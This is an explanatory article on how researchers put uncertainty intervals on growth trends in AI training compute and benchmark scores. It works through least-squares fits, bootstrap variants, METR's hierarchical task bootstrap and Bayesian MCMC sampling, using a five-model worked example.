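# Uncertainty in estimated growth trends of AI benchmark scores and training compute: bootstrap and Bayesian methods

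## Growth rates, doubling times and the data behind them

Researchers often summarize progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a growth rate. They list AI models by release date, record a number for each, such as the computation used to train it or its score on a set of tests, and fit a line through the numbers over time. The lists are short and the numbers are rough, so careful researchers report the slope of the line with an uncertainty interval. Two methods for estimating the interval are common. Bootstrap resampling refits the line to many datasets drawn at random from the original one and measures how much the slope varies. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution for the slope, chosen before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it.

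A typical estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI. It puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models (the leading ones of their day) at roughly 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. Over five years, 4x a year compounds to about 1,000-fold growth and 6x a year to about 7,800-fold. Readers may take the interval to mean that the true rate has a 90% chance of lying between 4x and 6x, which is either correct or a well-known mistake, depending on how the researcher calculated it.

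Some claims compare two slopes, which is harder than estimating one. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of internal data from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to METR's use of data on unreleased models. For the speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3. It also listed uncertainties that no formula applied to the scores could detect, such as the possibility that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

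### The log-linear model

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year traces an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. The standard model is therefore

log₂ y = a + b·t + error

where y is the quantity, t is time, a is the level of the line at t = 0, and b is the growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, b counts doublings per unit of time. The error term covers whatever separates a given AI model from the line, and on this scale it works as a factor: an error of +1 puts a model at twice the value on the line, and an error of −1 puts it at half.

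With time in years, the growth factor per year is 2 to the power b, and the doubling time is 1/b years. To go the other way, take the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. Epoch's 5x a year is log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings a year, or one doubling every 12/2.32 = 5.2 months. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, in which case the doubling time is 0.693/b.)

| Growth per year | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
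|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.00 | 12.0 months |
| 4x | 2.00 | 6.0 months |
| 5x | 2.32 | 5.2 months |
| 6x | 2.58 | 4.6 months |
| 10x | 3.32 | 3.6 months |

A symmetric interval for a growth rate becomes asymmetric when converted to a doubling time, because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the rate. If the estimate is 2 doublings a year, plus or minus 1, the doubling time is 6 months, with a range from 4 months (at 3 doublings a year) to 12 months (at 1 doubling a year). The asymmetry grows as the slope b becomes less certain. If the interval for b reaches zero, the data are compatible with no growth, and the doubling time has no upper limit. It is safer to calculate the interval for b and convert its endpoints at the last step than to put a plus-or-minus on the doubling time itself.

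### Training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer chip, used to train a model. Developers often do not report it plainly, in which case Epoch AI has to estimate it using the methods described in *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models.

Epoch prefers to count the operations when it knows enough about the model and its training data. For language models built on the transformer, the dominant design, the usual shortcut is 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. Otherwise it estimates compute from hardware use. The developer of iGPT-L, an image model, disclosed roughly 2,500 days of time on Nvidia's V100 chip. Epoch multiplied 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, by the chip's peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and by 0.3 for utilization (the share of peak speed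 that a real training run achieves), which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 0.3 is an assumption; utilization in large runs is typically 30–50%, and at 0.5 the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. For developers that disclose the least, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models of known compute. The points in this series therefore range from published figures to informed guesses, and Epoch's confidence grades range from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 31.

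The slope also depends on which models are included. In an analysis of what drives the growth of compute, Epoch AI excluded models fine-tuned from an existing one and kept only those released from 2018 onward that ranked in the top 10 by training compute at release. Compute for the remaining 63 models grew 4.17x a year, with an 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) of 3.74x to 4.62x. This is slower than the 5x above, but the two estimates cover different sets of models over different periods. Their ranges aren't directly comparable either, because the 5x estimate has a 90% interval. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, an 80% interval is about 22% narrower than a 90% interval from the same data.

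### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Percentages are hard to fit with a trend line because they stop at 0 and 100. A straight line through rising scores will eventually predict scores above 100%, and taking the logarithm of the score does not help because the ceiling remains. Near either end of the scale, models of different ability can also get almost the same score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. The floor can also be above zero, since random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns about 25%.

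The usual remedy is to work with the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, because this scale has no upper or lower limit. A rise from 95% to 98% is about as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 72%, which fits the intuition that the last few questions are the hard ones. The transformation cannot recover information from a test on which every model scores 0% or 100%. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a longer series has to join several of them.

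The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by giving every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. As set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together without using release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores rather than the method. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and yields scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

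The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

ECI is already on a log-odds type of scale, so analysts fit the line to it directly, without taking another logarithm. The growth rate is therefore in points per year, and there is no doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. When the index launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. If that ratio still holds, 14 points a year would correspond roughly to a doubling of the time horizon every 4.3 months.

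Such conversions can give inconsistent figures. Using an earlier version of the scale, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. In their main text, they convert this to a horizon doubling time of around 5 months, but their formula gives 4.1, which they round to 4 in a footnote. Applying the formula to the ends of the interval gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months, without allowing for error in the formula itself.

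### Time horizons

METR's measure has more natural units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. According to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

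To make one data point, METR first needs human times. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no usable time it relies mainly on an expert's estimate. It then has the AI model attempt each task several times. As METR (2026) explains, the suite has about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long, and for each AI model METR fits the curve

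P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as in the ECI. The difference is that METR takes the difficulty of a task from the human clock, while Epoch infers the difficulty of a benchmark from the scores.

The last step is to fit a straight line to log h against release date. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for models from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, with 110 minutes. They found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Unlike the interval in the made-up example above, this one extends further below the estimate (41 days) than above it (33 days). The interval for the slope was already asymmetric, running from 1.52 to 2.20 doublings per year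 around an estimate of 1.76. It comes from resampling the tasks, and resampled intervals need not be symmetric.

### A line through five models

In January 2026, METR moved to an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and published a table of old and new horizons. The first three columns of the example below list five models from 2025 with their new horizons, and day 0 is 24 February 2025. The other columns come from a least-squares fit, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the observed value minus the value on the line, measured here in doublings.

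| Model | Day | 50% horizon (min) | log₂ of horizon | Line (min) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 | 5.907 | 70 | −0.227 |
| o3 | 51 | 121 | 6.919 | 95 | +0.352 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 101 | 6.658 | 117 | −0.214 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 214 | 7.741 | 184 | +0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 320 | 8.322 | 350 | −0.128 |

The average day is 115 and the average log₂ horizon is 7.109. Multiplying each model's difference from the average day by its difference from the average log₂ horizon, then adding the five products, gives 385.7. The squared differences from the average day add up to 45,470. The slope is therefore 385.7/45,470 = 0.00848 doublings a day, and the doubling time is 1/0.00848 = 118 days.

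The standard error of the slope estimates how much the slope would typically vary if the scatter around the line fell differently each time. The squared residuals add up to 0.2845, and five points minus the two estimated numbers (a and b) leave 3 degrees of freedom. The typical scatter is therefore √(0.2845/3) = 0.308 doublings, or a factor of about 1.24. Dividing this by √45,470 gives a standard error of 0.00144. Less scatter or a longer stretch of time would reduce it, and the same five residuals over twice as many days would halve it.

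Five points leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter around the line, so that estimate is very imprecise, and the points can easily lie closer to a line than they should by chance. Student's t-distribution accounts for this. With three degrees of freedom, a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 3.18 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. The interval for the slope is then 0.00389 to 0.01308 doublings a day, which is a doubling time of 76 to 257 days, or growth of 2.7x to 27x a year. Using 1.96 would treat the amount of scatter as known and give an interval that is too narrow, from 0.00565 to 0.01131 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 88 to 177 days.

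### What the percentage refers to

The 76-to-257-day range is a 95% confidence interval, and the 95% describes the procedure that produced it. If new random scatter were drawn many times for the same five dates, and an interval calculated each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true slope. The percentage that actually do is called the procedure's coverage. The t-interval has exactly 95% coverage if the errors are independent, equally spread and normally distributed. Under the same conditions, with five points, the interval built with 1.96 has about 86% coverage, so it misses the true slope nearly three times as often as a 95% interval should.

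A confidence interval shows how much an estimate would vary if some part of the study were repeated. For the five-point line, that part is the scatter of models around the trend, and for METR's intervals it is the choice of tasks. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) illustrates this with its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the tasks were redrawn at random, the estimated horizon would fall below the lower end 2.5% of the time. However, a set of tasks that happens to be hard lowers the estimates for all models together and has little effect on the slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust their slope more than the horizon of any single model.

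A credible interval comes from Bayesian inference. Given the model, the data and the probabilities assumed beforehand, the true value lies inside a 95% credible interval with 95% probability, which is how most people want to read an interval. Epoch's ranges for individual ECI scores are 90% credible intervals. Someone has to choose the prior probabilities, and with five data points that choice can strongly affect the interval.

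A prediction interval estimates where the next observation will fall. The five-point line reaches 10 hours when extended to day 365, and the 95% confidence interval for the line at that date is 4.3 to 23.5 hours. A new model would also scatter around the line, so the prediction interval is wider, at 3.4 to 30 hours. METR estimates 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added to its chart in February 2026. That falls within the prediction interval, but the interval is so wide that most plausible values would have too.

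These figures are not METR's own estimate of the trend. The five models are a selection, and not all of them set a record, since Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 with a shorter horizon. Dropping it changes the doubling time only from 118 to 120 days. The horizons used here also predate a March 2026 correction, which METR says lowered those of recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, by the full 20%, the doubling time would rise from 118 to 136 days.

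METR's own doubling times depend heavily on the starting year. In the January release, METR gives 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 88.6 days for models since 2024, the last without an interval. The first and last differ by more than a factor of two, so a forecast would depend heavily on which trend it extends. All three fall between 76 and 257 days, so the five models do not distinguish between them.

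## How bootstrap resampling puts an interval on a growth rate

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979 in *Bootstrap Methods: Another Look at the Jackknife*, estimates how much a fitted slope would vary across fresh datasets. Researchers have only one dataset of AI models, so they use it as a stand-in for the population it came from, draw many new datasets from it, fit a line to each and see how much the slopes differ. Unlike the t-interval, the bootstrap does not require normally distributed errors or, in its most common form, errors with equal spread.

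For a growth rate, the procedure is as follows:

1. List the data as n rows, each with one model's release date and the logarithm of its value.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Fit the line to the drawn rows and record the slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically between 500 and 10,000.
5. Sort the slopes. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval, called the percentile interval.

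### Every resample of the five models

Five draws from five models give 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples, few enough to list in full, so random draws are unnecessary. Only 126 are distinct if order is ignored. A typical resample contains Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 twice and Claude Opus 4.5. Its slope is 0.00844 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 119 days, compared with 118 days for the original data.

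Five resamples contain a single model repeated five times, so no line can be fitted to them. Another 300, or 9.6% of all resamples, contain only two distinct models, so the line joins two points. Thirty of these contain only o3 and Claude Opus 4, which came out 36 days after o3 and has a shorter horizon. Their slope is −0.0072, which means the horizon halves every 138 days. Another thirty contain only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 and give a doubling time of 50 days.

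The interval runs from the 78th lowest slope to the 78th highest, because 78 is 2.5% of the 3,120 resamples with a slope. This gives 0.00619 to 0.01151 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 87 to 162 days, compared with 76 to 257 days for the t-interval. Both ends of the bootstrap interval come from resamples with only three distinct models. The lower slope comes from resamples with GPT-5 twice, Claude Opus 4.5 twice and o3 once, and the upper one from resamples with Claude Opus 4 twice, GPT-5 twice and Claude 3.7 Sonnet once.

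### Rows, residuals and fitted models

Resampling rows requires the fewest assumptions. The rows must be independent draws from one population, but the scatter can vary from year to year, and the trend need not be exactly straight (the slope is then that of the best-fitting line). However, the dates change from one resample to the next, and a resample that leaves out the earliest and latest models gives a much less certain slope than the real data.

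Resampling residuals keeps the dates fixed. The researcher fits the line once, draws five residuals with replacement, adds them to the fitted values and refits the line. A residual from February can therefore be added to the fitted value for a model from November. This makes sense only if the straight line is the right shape and the errors have the same spread at every date.

In a parametric bootstrap, the researcher draws new errors from a chosen distribution rather than from the observed residuals. For the five models, this could be a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.308 doublings, the scatter estimated earlier. The number of distinct errors is then not limited by the number of observations, which is useful in a small sample, but the method requires the chosen distribution to be right.

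| Method | Slope (doublings a day) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Rows, percentile interval | 0.00619 to 0.01151 | 87 to 162 days |
| Residuals, percentile interval (approximate) | 0.00629 to 0.01067 | 94 to 159 days |
| Parametric, percentile interval | 0.00565 to 0.01131 | 88 to 177 days |
| Student's t | 0.00389 to 0.01308 | 76 to 257 days |

All the methods in the table assume independent errors. If the errors of neighbouring models are correlated, a researcher can resample blocks or clusters of models instead.

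### Why percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples

The three bootstrap intervals in the table are much narrower than the t-interval, and the reason is easiest to see with residual resampling. A least-squares line is fitted to pass as close as possible to the points, so the residuals are on average smaller than the true errors. The t-formula corrects for this by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by 3 instead of 5. Residual resampling doesn't make this correction, so the standard deviation of its slopes is √(0.2845/5)/√45,470 = 0.00112, compared with a standard error of 0.00144 from the formula.

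The percentile interval also doesn't widen, as a Student's t interval does, to account for uncertainty in the estimated scatter. If the resampled slopes are roughly normal, the interval extends 1.96 × 0.00112, or 1.52 standard errors, on either side of the estimate. A 95% interval should extend 3.18 standard errors. If the errors are independent and normal, the narrower interval covers the true slope only about 77% of the time, so it misses more than four times as often as it should.

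Researchers can remove part of the shortfall by multiplying the residuals by √(5/3) before resampling. The shortfall also shrinks quickly as the sample grows. By the same calculation, an 80% interval from 63 models is about 3% too narrow, and a 90% interval from 38 models is about 5% too narrow.

The required sample size depends on what the researcher is estimating. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of bootstrap and formula-based intervals on 24 image-analysis tasks, with 19 trained models for each of two types of task, for a total of 456 task-model combinations. Reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the performance measure and how it was averaged. These results are for average performance on test images, not slopes over time, so the thresholds don't carry over to growth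 rates. Still, five models, or the 11 record-setting ones in METR's January update, would be a small sample by any of these thresholds.

### Repairs and their limits

The simplest variant is the basic bootstrap, which reflects the percentile interval around the original estimate. If the resampled slopes extend further above the estimate than below it, the true slope is likely to lie further below the estimate than above it. For the five models, the reflected interval is 93 to 183 days. Reflection doesn't change the width of the slope interval, so it can't correct one that is too narrow.

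The bootstrap-t adjusts the interval's width directly. For each resample, the researcher subtracts the original slope from the new one and divides the difference by the new slope's standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace the 3.18 from Student's t. This usually improves coverage in moderately large samples.

The method fails on five rows. In the 300 resamples with only two distinct models, the line fits perfectly, so the standard error is zero and the ratio is infinite. The ratio is minus infinity in 120 of them (3.8% of all the resamples with a slope) and plus infinity in 180 (5.8%). Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. The method works with a parametric bootstrap that draws normal errors, but it then reproduces the t-interval of 76 to 257 days, which the formula gives with far less effort.

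Another common fix is the BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") interval, which uses the same resampled slopes but takes its endpoints from different percentiles. Two corrections determine those percentiles, one based on the share of resampled slopes below the original estimate and one based on how skewed the changes in the estimate are when the researcher leaves out one model at a time.

For the five models, BCa replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 0.7th and 93.3rd. The lower end falls among the 30 resamples that contain only o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the interval runs from −0.0072 to 0.0112 doublings a day. Taken literally, the data would be compatible with a horizon that halves every 138 days. The lower end also depends on how the researcher counts ties. In 120 resamples every model appears once, so the slope equals the original estimate. If the researcher counts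 these resamples as lying below the estimate, the lower end rises to 0.0053, a doubling time of 188 days.

Correcting the bootstrap cannot add information that is missing from five data points. For a series this short, the t-interval is the better choice unless there is good reason to think its assumptions are badly wrong, and five points are too few to give much evidence of that.

### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

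METR has few AI models but many tasks, and its bootstrap resamples the tasks. The tasks come in families of similar tasks. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with 1 to 20 tasks each. If an AI model fails one task in a family, it will probably fail the others too, so resampling the tasks as if they were unrelated would overstate how much METR knows about a model's ability.

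METR therefore uses a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws families with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. With 80 families, a draw includes about 51 of them (63%) on average. The data behind the March note typically had eight attempts per task, and METR now starts six.

METR then refits the success curve to the drawn attempts and calculates the horizon from it. The fit weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times. METR recalculates these weights for every draw.

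For each bootstrap draw, METR fits a line through the logarithms of the resampled horizons, and the line's slope gives a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the percentiles of the resulting doubling times to get an interval of 166 to 240 days around their estimate of 207 days.

Kwa and colleagues describe their interval as a bootstrap over families, tasks and runs, so the same AI models appear in all 10,000 fits. They resample the models only in a separate sensitivity analysis of when the horizon will reach one month of working time (167 hours). In that analysis, they vary tasks, runs, models, human task times and analysis settings one at a time and then together. The combined variation gives an 80% interval about two years wide. In an earlier version of the paper, they attribute most of that width to tasks and runs.

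#### Shared or separate draws

The slope varies far more across resamples if each AI model gets its own draw of tasks than if all the models share one. A hard set of tasks barely changes the slope when it is shared, because the models' horizons tend to fall together. With separate draws, one model's horizon may fall while the next one's rises.

METR's January release (2026) gives a 95% interval for each model's horizon, such as 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the logarithms of the horizons are normally distributed with these intervals and vary independently, the 95% interval for the five-model line's doubling time is about 77 to 253 days. If they are still normal but all move together, each by the same number of its own standard errors, the interval shrinks to about 105 to 135 days.

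Kwa and colleagues report that the errors are highly correlated between models, but the March note describes the bootstrap as running independently for each AI model. Independent resampling is fine for the interval on a single horizon. But an interval on a trend computed from METR's resampled horizons will be far too wide unless each draw of tasks was applied to all the models.

#### Questions the task bootstrap does not fit

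More tasks make these intervals narrower. METR reports that when it enlarged its suite, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

An interval of this kind can also be too wide for the question being asked. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it ran five AI models on the same tasks under both systems. All the new horizons fell within the old intervals, but those intervals include the variation that comes from drawing a different set of tasks, and here the tasks had not changed. METR therefore also compared the scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software.

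The same problem affects the comparison of the old and new task suites. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 with the new one, which is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. As METR points out, that interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks. A change of 34 days is therefore more notable than it would be if all the tasks were new.

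### Epoch AI's resampling of models

In its analysis of the growth in training compute, Epoch AI resamples the AI models, which METR holds fixed. It draws models with replacement, refits the log-linear trend and repeats this 500 times. This is the same row resampling as in the five-model example, applied to a longer list. Each model's recorded compute stays the same in every draw.

The number of bootstrap draws determines how precisely Epoch can estimate the ends of its interval. With 500 draws, 50 slopes lie below the 10th percentile, and a rerun with new random numbers would typically move the lower limit of 3.74x a year by about 0.02, which is negligible. Running 50,000 draws would reduce this error further, but it would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 63 models.

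Drawing whole rows also makes it easy to compare trends. Epoch AI splits compute into hardware speed, hardware quantity and training time. For models with all three figures, it multiplies them and checks whether the product grows as fast as the recorded compute. Both slopes come from the same draw of models, so their difference in each draw reflects any errors they share. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.7, which includes zero, so Epoch AI finds no significant gap.

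A forecast can also use the resampled slopes. In a study of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. It also estimated a limit of around nine months, with considerable uncertainty, beyond which a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms than to train for longer. Epoch repeatedly picked one resampled trend and one resampled limit at random and calculated when they would meet. The median date was May 2027, and 90% of the dates fell between August 2025 and September 2029.

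### What each interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation among the units it resamples. METR's interval covers sampling variation in tasks and attempts, with the set of AI models held fixed. Epoch resamples the models instead and holds their compute figures fixed. Independent errors in those figures still affect Epoch's interval indirectly, because they add to the scatter around the fitted line. An error that affects all the models equally is not reflected in the interval, because it is present in every resample.

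People usually cite a growth rate as evidence of an underlying pace that might continue. For that purpose, the particular releases are only one way things could have turned out. A developer might have delayed one model by three months, or trained another with twice the compute. The slope is therefore uncertain even if the list contains every model that set a record and there is no larger population of frontier models to draw from. If the question is only how fast the records rose, the slope of the line through a complete list is simply a fact. METR's trend interval does not account for variation in releases, which could matter a good deal with 11 record-setting models.

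However, resampling rows only roughly imitates such alternative histories. It deletes some releases and duplicates others, whereas a real delay would also have changed which later models set records. Resampling also keeps the rules for choosing models fixed. Epoch AI tested some of these rules separately, by taking the top 5, 10 or 15 models and by starting in different years. Most results barely changed. The exception was the growth of hardware speed, which was 1.41x a year from 2018 onward, with an 80% interval of 1.36x to 1.48x. Starting one year earlier raised the estimate to 1.6x, well outside that interval.

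## How a Bayesian posterior is computed by MCMC

Unlike the bootstrap, which resamples the dataset, Bayesian inference keeps the dataset fixed and updates a probability distribution for the slope. For a straight line fitted to a few points, a formula gives the updated distribution. Most larger models have no such formula, so researchers approximate the distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw a long sequence of parameter values from it.

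### Bayes' rule for a trend line

The log-linear model has three unknowns: the intercept a, the slope b and the standard deviation σ of the scatter around the line. Bayes' rule for them is

p(a, b, σ | y) ∝ p(y | a, b, σ) × p(a, b, σ)

where y stands for the observed log horizons and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability that the researcher gives to each combination of a, b and σ before using the data. The middle term is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed horizons would be if that combination were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product so that it adds up to 1 gives the posterior, on the left.

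If the errors are independent and normal, each AI model contributes a factor of (1/σ)·e^(−r²/2σ²) to the likelihood, where r is its residual from the proposed line. A line far from the points has large residuals and therefore a low likelihood. Raising σ makes large residuals more probable, but it also shrinks the 1/σ term in every factor.

A common default is a flat prior on the intercept and slope, which treats all values as equally plausible, with a prior proportional to 1/σ² on the variance σ². As Hitchcock derives in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, the coefficients then have a t-distribution with n − k degrees of freedom, for n observations and k coefficients. The five-model example has 5 − 2 = 3. The height of the posterior at slope b is proportional to

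(1 + t²/3)^(−2), with t = (b − 0.00848)/0.00144

If σ were known, the height would be proportional to e^(−t²/2), a normal curve. Three standard errors from the centre, the normal curve has fallen to 1/90 of its peak, and the t-distribution only to 1/16. The t-distribution has more probability in its tails because it averages over the values of σ compatible with the data.

The middle 95% of this posterior runs from 0.00389 to 0.01308 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 76 to 257 days. The classical t-interval has the same limits, but the Bayesian interval means that the true doubling time lies between them with 95% probability, provided that the trend is straight, the errors are independent and normal, and the priors are acceptable. An informative prior, one that favours some slopes over others, would change the limits.

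The posterior also gives the probability of any other range. Under the five-model posterior, the doubling time has about a 7% probability of being below 88.6 days, METR's figure for models since 2024, and about a 5% probability of being above 196.5 days, METR's figure for the whole series. The probability that horizons are shrinking is about 0.5%.

### Why larger models need sampling

Rescaling the posterior requires adding up likelihood times prior over every combination of the unknowns. With three unknowns, trying 100 values of each means a million combinations, which a computer can handle. A model of METR's data with one difficulty for each of 228 tasks and one ability for each of 26 AI models has 254 unknowns. Trying only two values of each would mean about 3 × 10⁷⁶ combinations.

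A grid also wastes nearly all its points, because few of them fall where most of the probability lies. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) explains this by dividing the range of each unknown into three. The cell around the posterior's peak then takes up a third of the space with one unknown, 1/27 with three and, by the same rule, 1/59,049 with ten. The posterior density is highest at the peak, but the space near it is so small that most of the probability lies farther out, in a thin surrounding region called the typical set.

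Even a fairly simple statistical model can require sampling. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) assume that each AI model's accuracies on different tasks come from a common distribution, whose shape they also estimate. The resulting posterior has no formula, so they use Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one unknown, or a group of them, while holding the others at their current values.

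### One Metropolis step

MCMC goes back to a 1953 paper by Metropolis and colleagues, who used it to simulate molecules, according to *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012). Their algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior's heights at two points. The unknown rescaling factor is the same at both, so it cancels.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the scatter in the five-model example is known. The likelihood of the slope is then a normal curve centred on 0.00848 with a standard error of 0.00144. The prior is flat. The sequence of draws, called a chain, has reached a slope of 0.0085.

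1. Add a random number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, to the current slope. Suppose this gives a proposal of 0.0100.
2. Divide the posterior's height at the proposal by its height at the current slope. The proposal is 1.05 standard errors above the centre (before rounding), where the curve has e^(−1.05²/2) = 0.58 of its peak height. The current slope is almost exactly at the peak, so the ratio is about 0.58.
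3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.58, move to 0.0100. Otherwise stay, and record 0.0085 a second time.
4. Repeat from the current slope.

If the ratio is above 1, the algorithm always accepts the proposal. Starting from 0.0100, it would therefore accept any proposal closer to the centre, but it would accept a move to 0.0130 only 1.3% of the time.

This rule makes the chain record each slope in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose the chain already spends 0.58 times as long near 0.0100 as near 0.0085. It accepts 58% of the proposed moves from 0.0085 to 0.0100 and all those proposed in the other direction, so equal numbers of moves go each way and the ratio stays the same. If the chain had spent too long near 0.0100, more moves would leave 0.0100 than arrive, and the ratio would fall back toward 0.58.

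The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a long chain would be close to 0.00565 and 0.01131, or 88 to 177 days. This range is narrower than 76 to 257 days because the example treats the scatter as known. To recover the wider range, the algorithm has to vary a, b and σ together, or use the t-distribution's height in step 2. With the t-distribution, it would accept the same proposal with probability 0.53.

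The size of the proposed moves affects how quickly the chain explores the posterior. If the moves have a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the slope, the algorithm accepts 70% of them. If they are a tenth as large, it accepts 97%, but each move barely changes the slope. If they are ten times as large, it accepts 13%, so the chain repeats the same value many times.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the No-U-Turn Sampler

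With hundreds of unknowns, random moves work poorly at any size. Large moves almost always land outside the typical set, so the algorithm rejects them, while small moves take a very long time to cross it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient (slope) of the posterior to choose a direction. Following the gradient alone would lead to the peak, where there is little probability, so HMC also gives the current point a random momentum. Betancourt compares the point to a satellite, the peak to a planet and the gradient to the planet's gravity. A satellite at rest falls onto the planet, but enough sideways momentum keeps it in orbit, which corresponds to the typical set, the region that holds most of the probability. HMC calculates the point's path in many small steps and proposes the point at the end. The steps only approximate the true path, so HMC corrects for their error with a Metropolis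 acceptance rule. Because the error is usually small, it accepts most proposals, even those far from the starting point.

Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, report that the computation needed for an independent draw grows roughly as the square of the number of unknowns with the Metropolis algorithm, and as the 5/4 power of that number with HMC. Going from 3 unknowns to 254 would multiply the computation by about 7,200 with Metropolis and 260 with HMC.

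The researcher still has to choose the size and number of HMC's steps. With too few steps, the chain wanders slowly, as it does in Metropolis, and with too many, the path loops back towards its start. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which Hoffman and Gelman introduced, chooses the number automatically. It extends the path by 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, each time forwards or backwards at random. When the path, or certain sections of it, begins to turn back on itself, NUTS stops and picks the next draw from the points it has calculated. If it extended the path in only one direction until it turned, the chain might converge to the wrong distribution. NUTS also tunes the step size during a warm-up period, whose draws the researcher discards.

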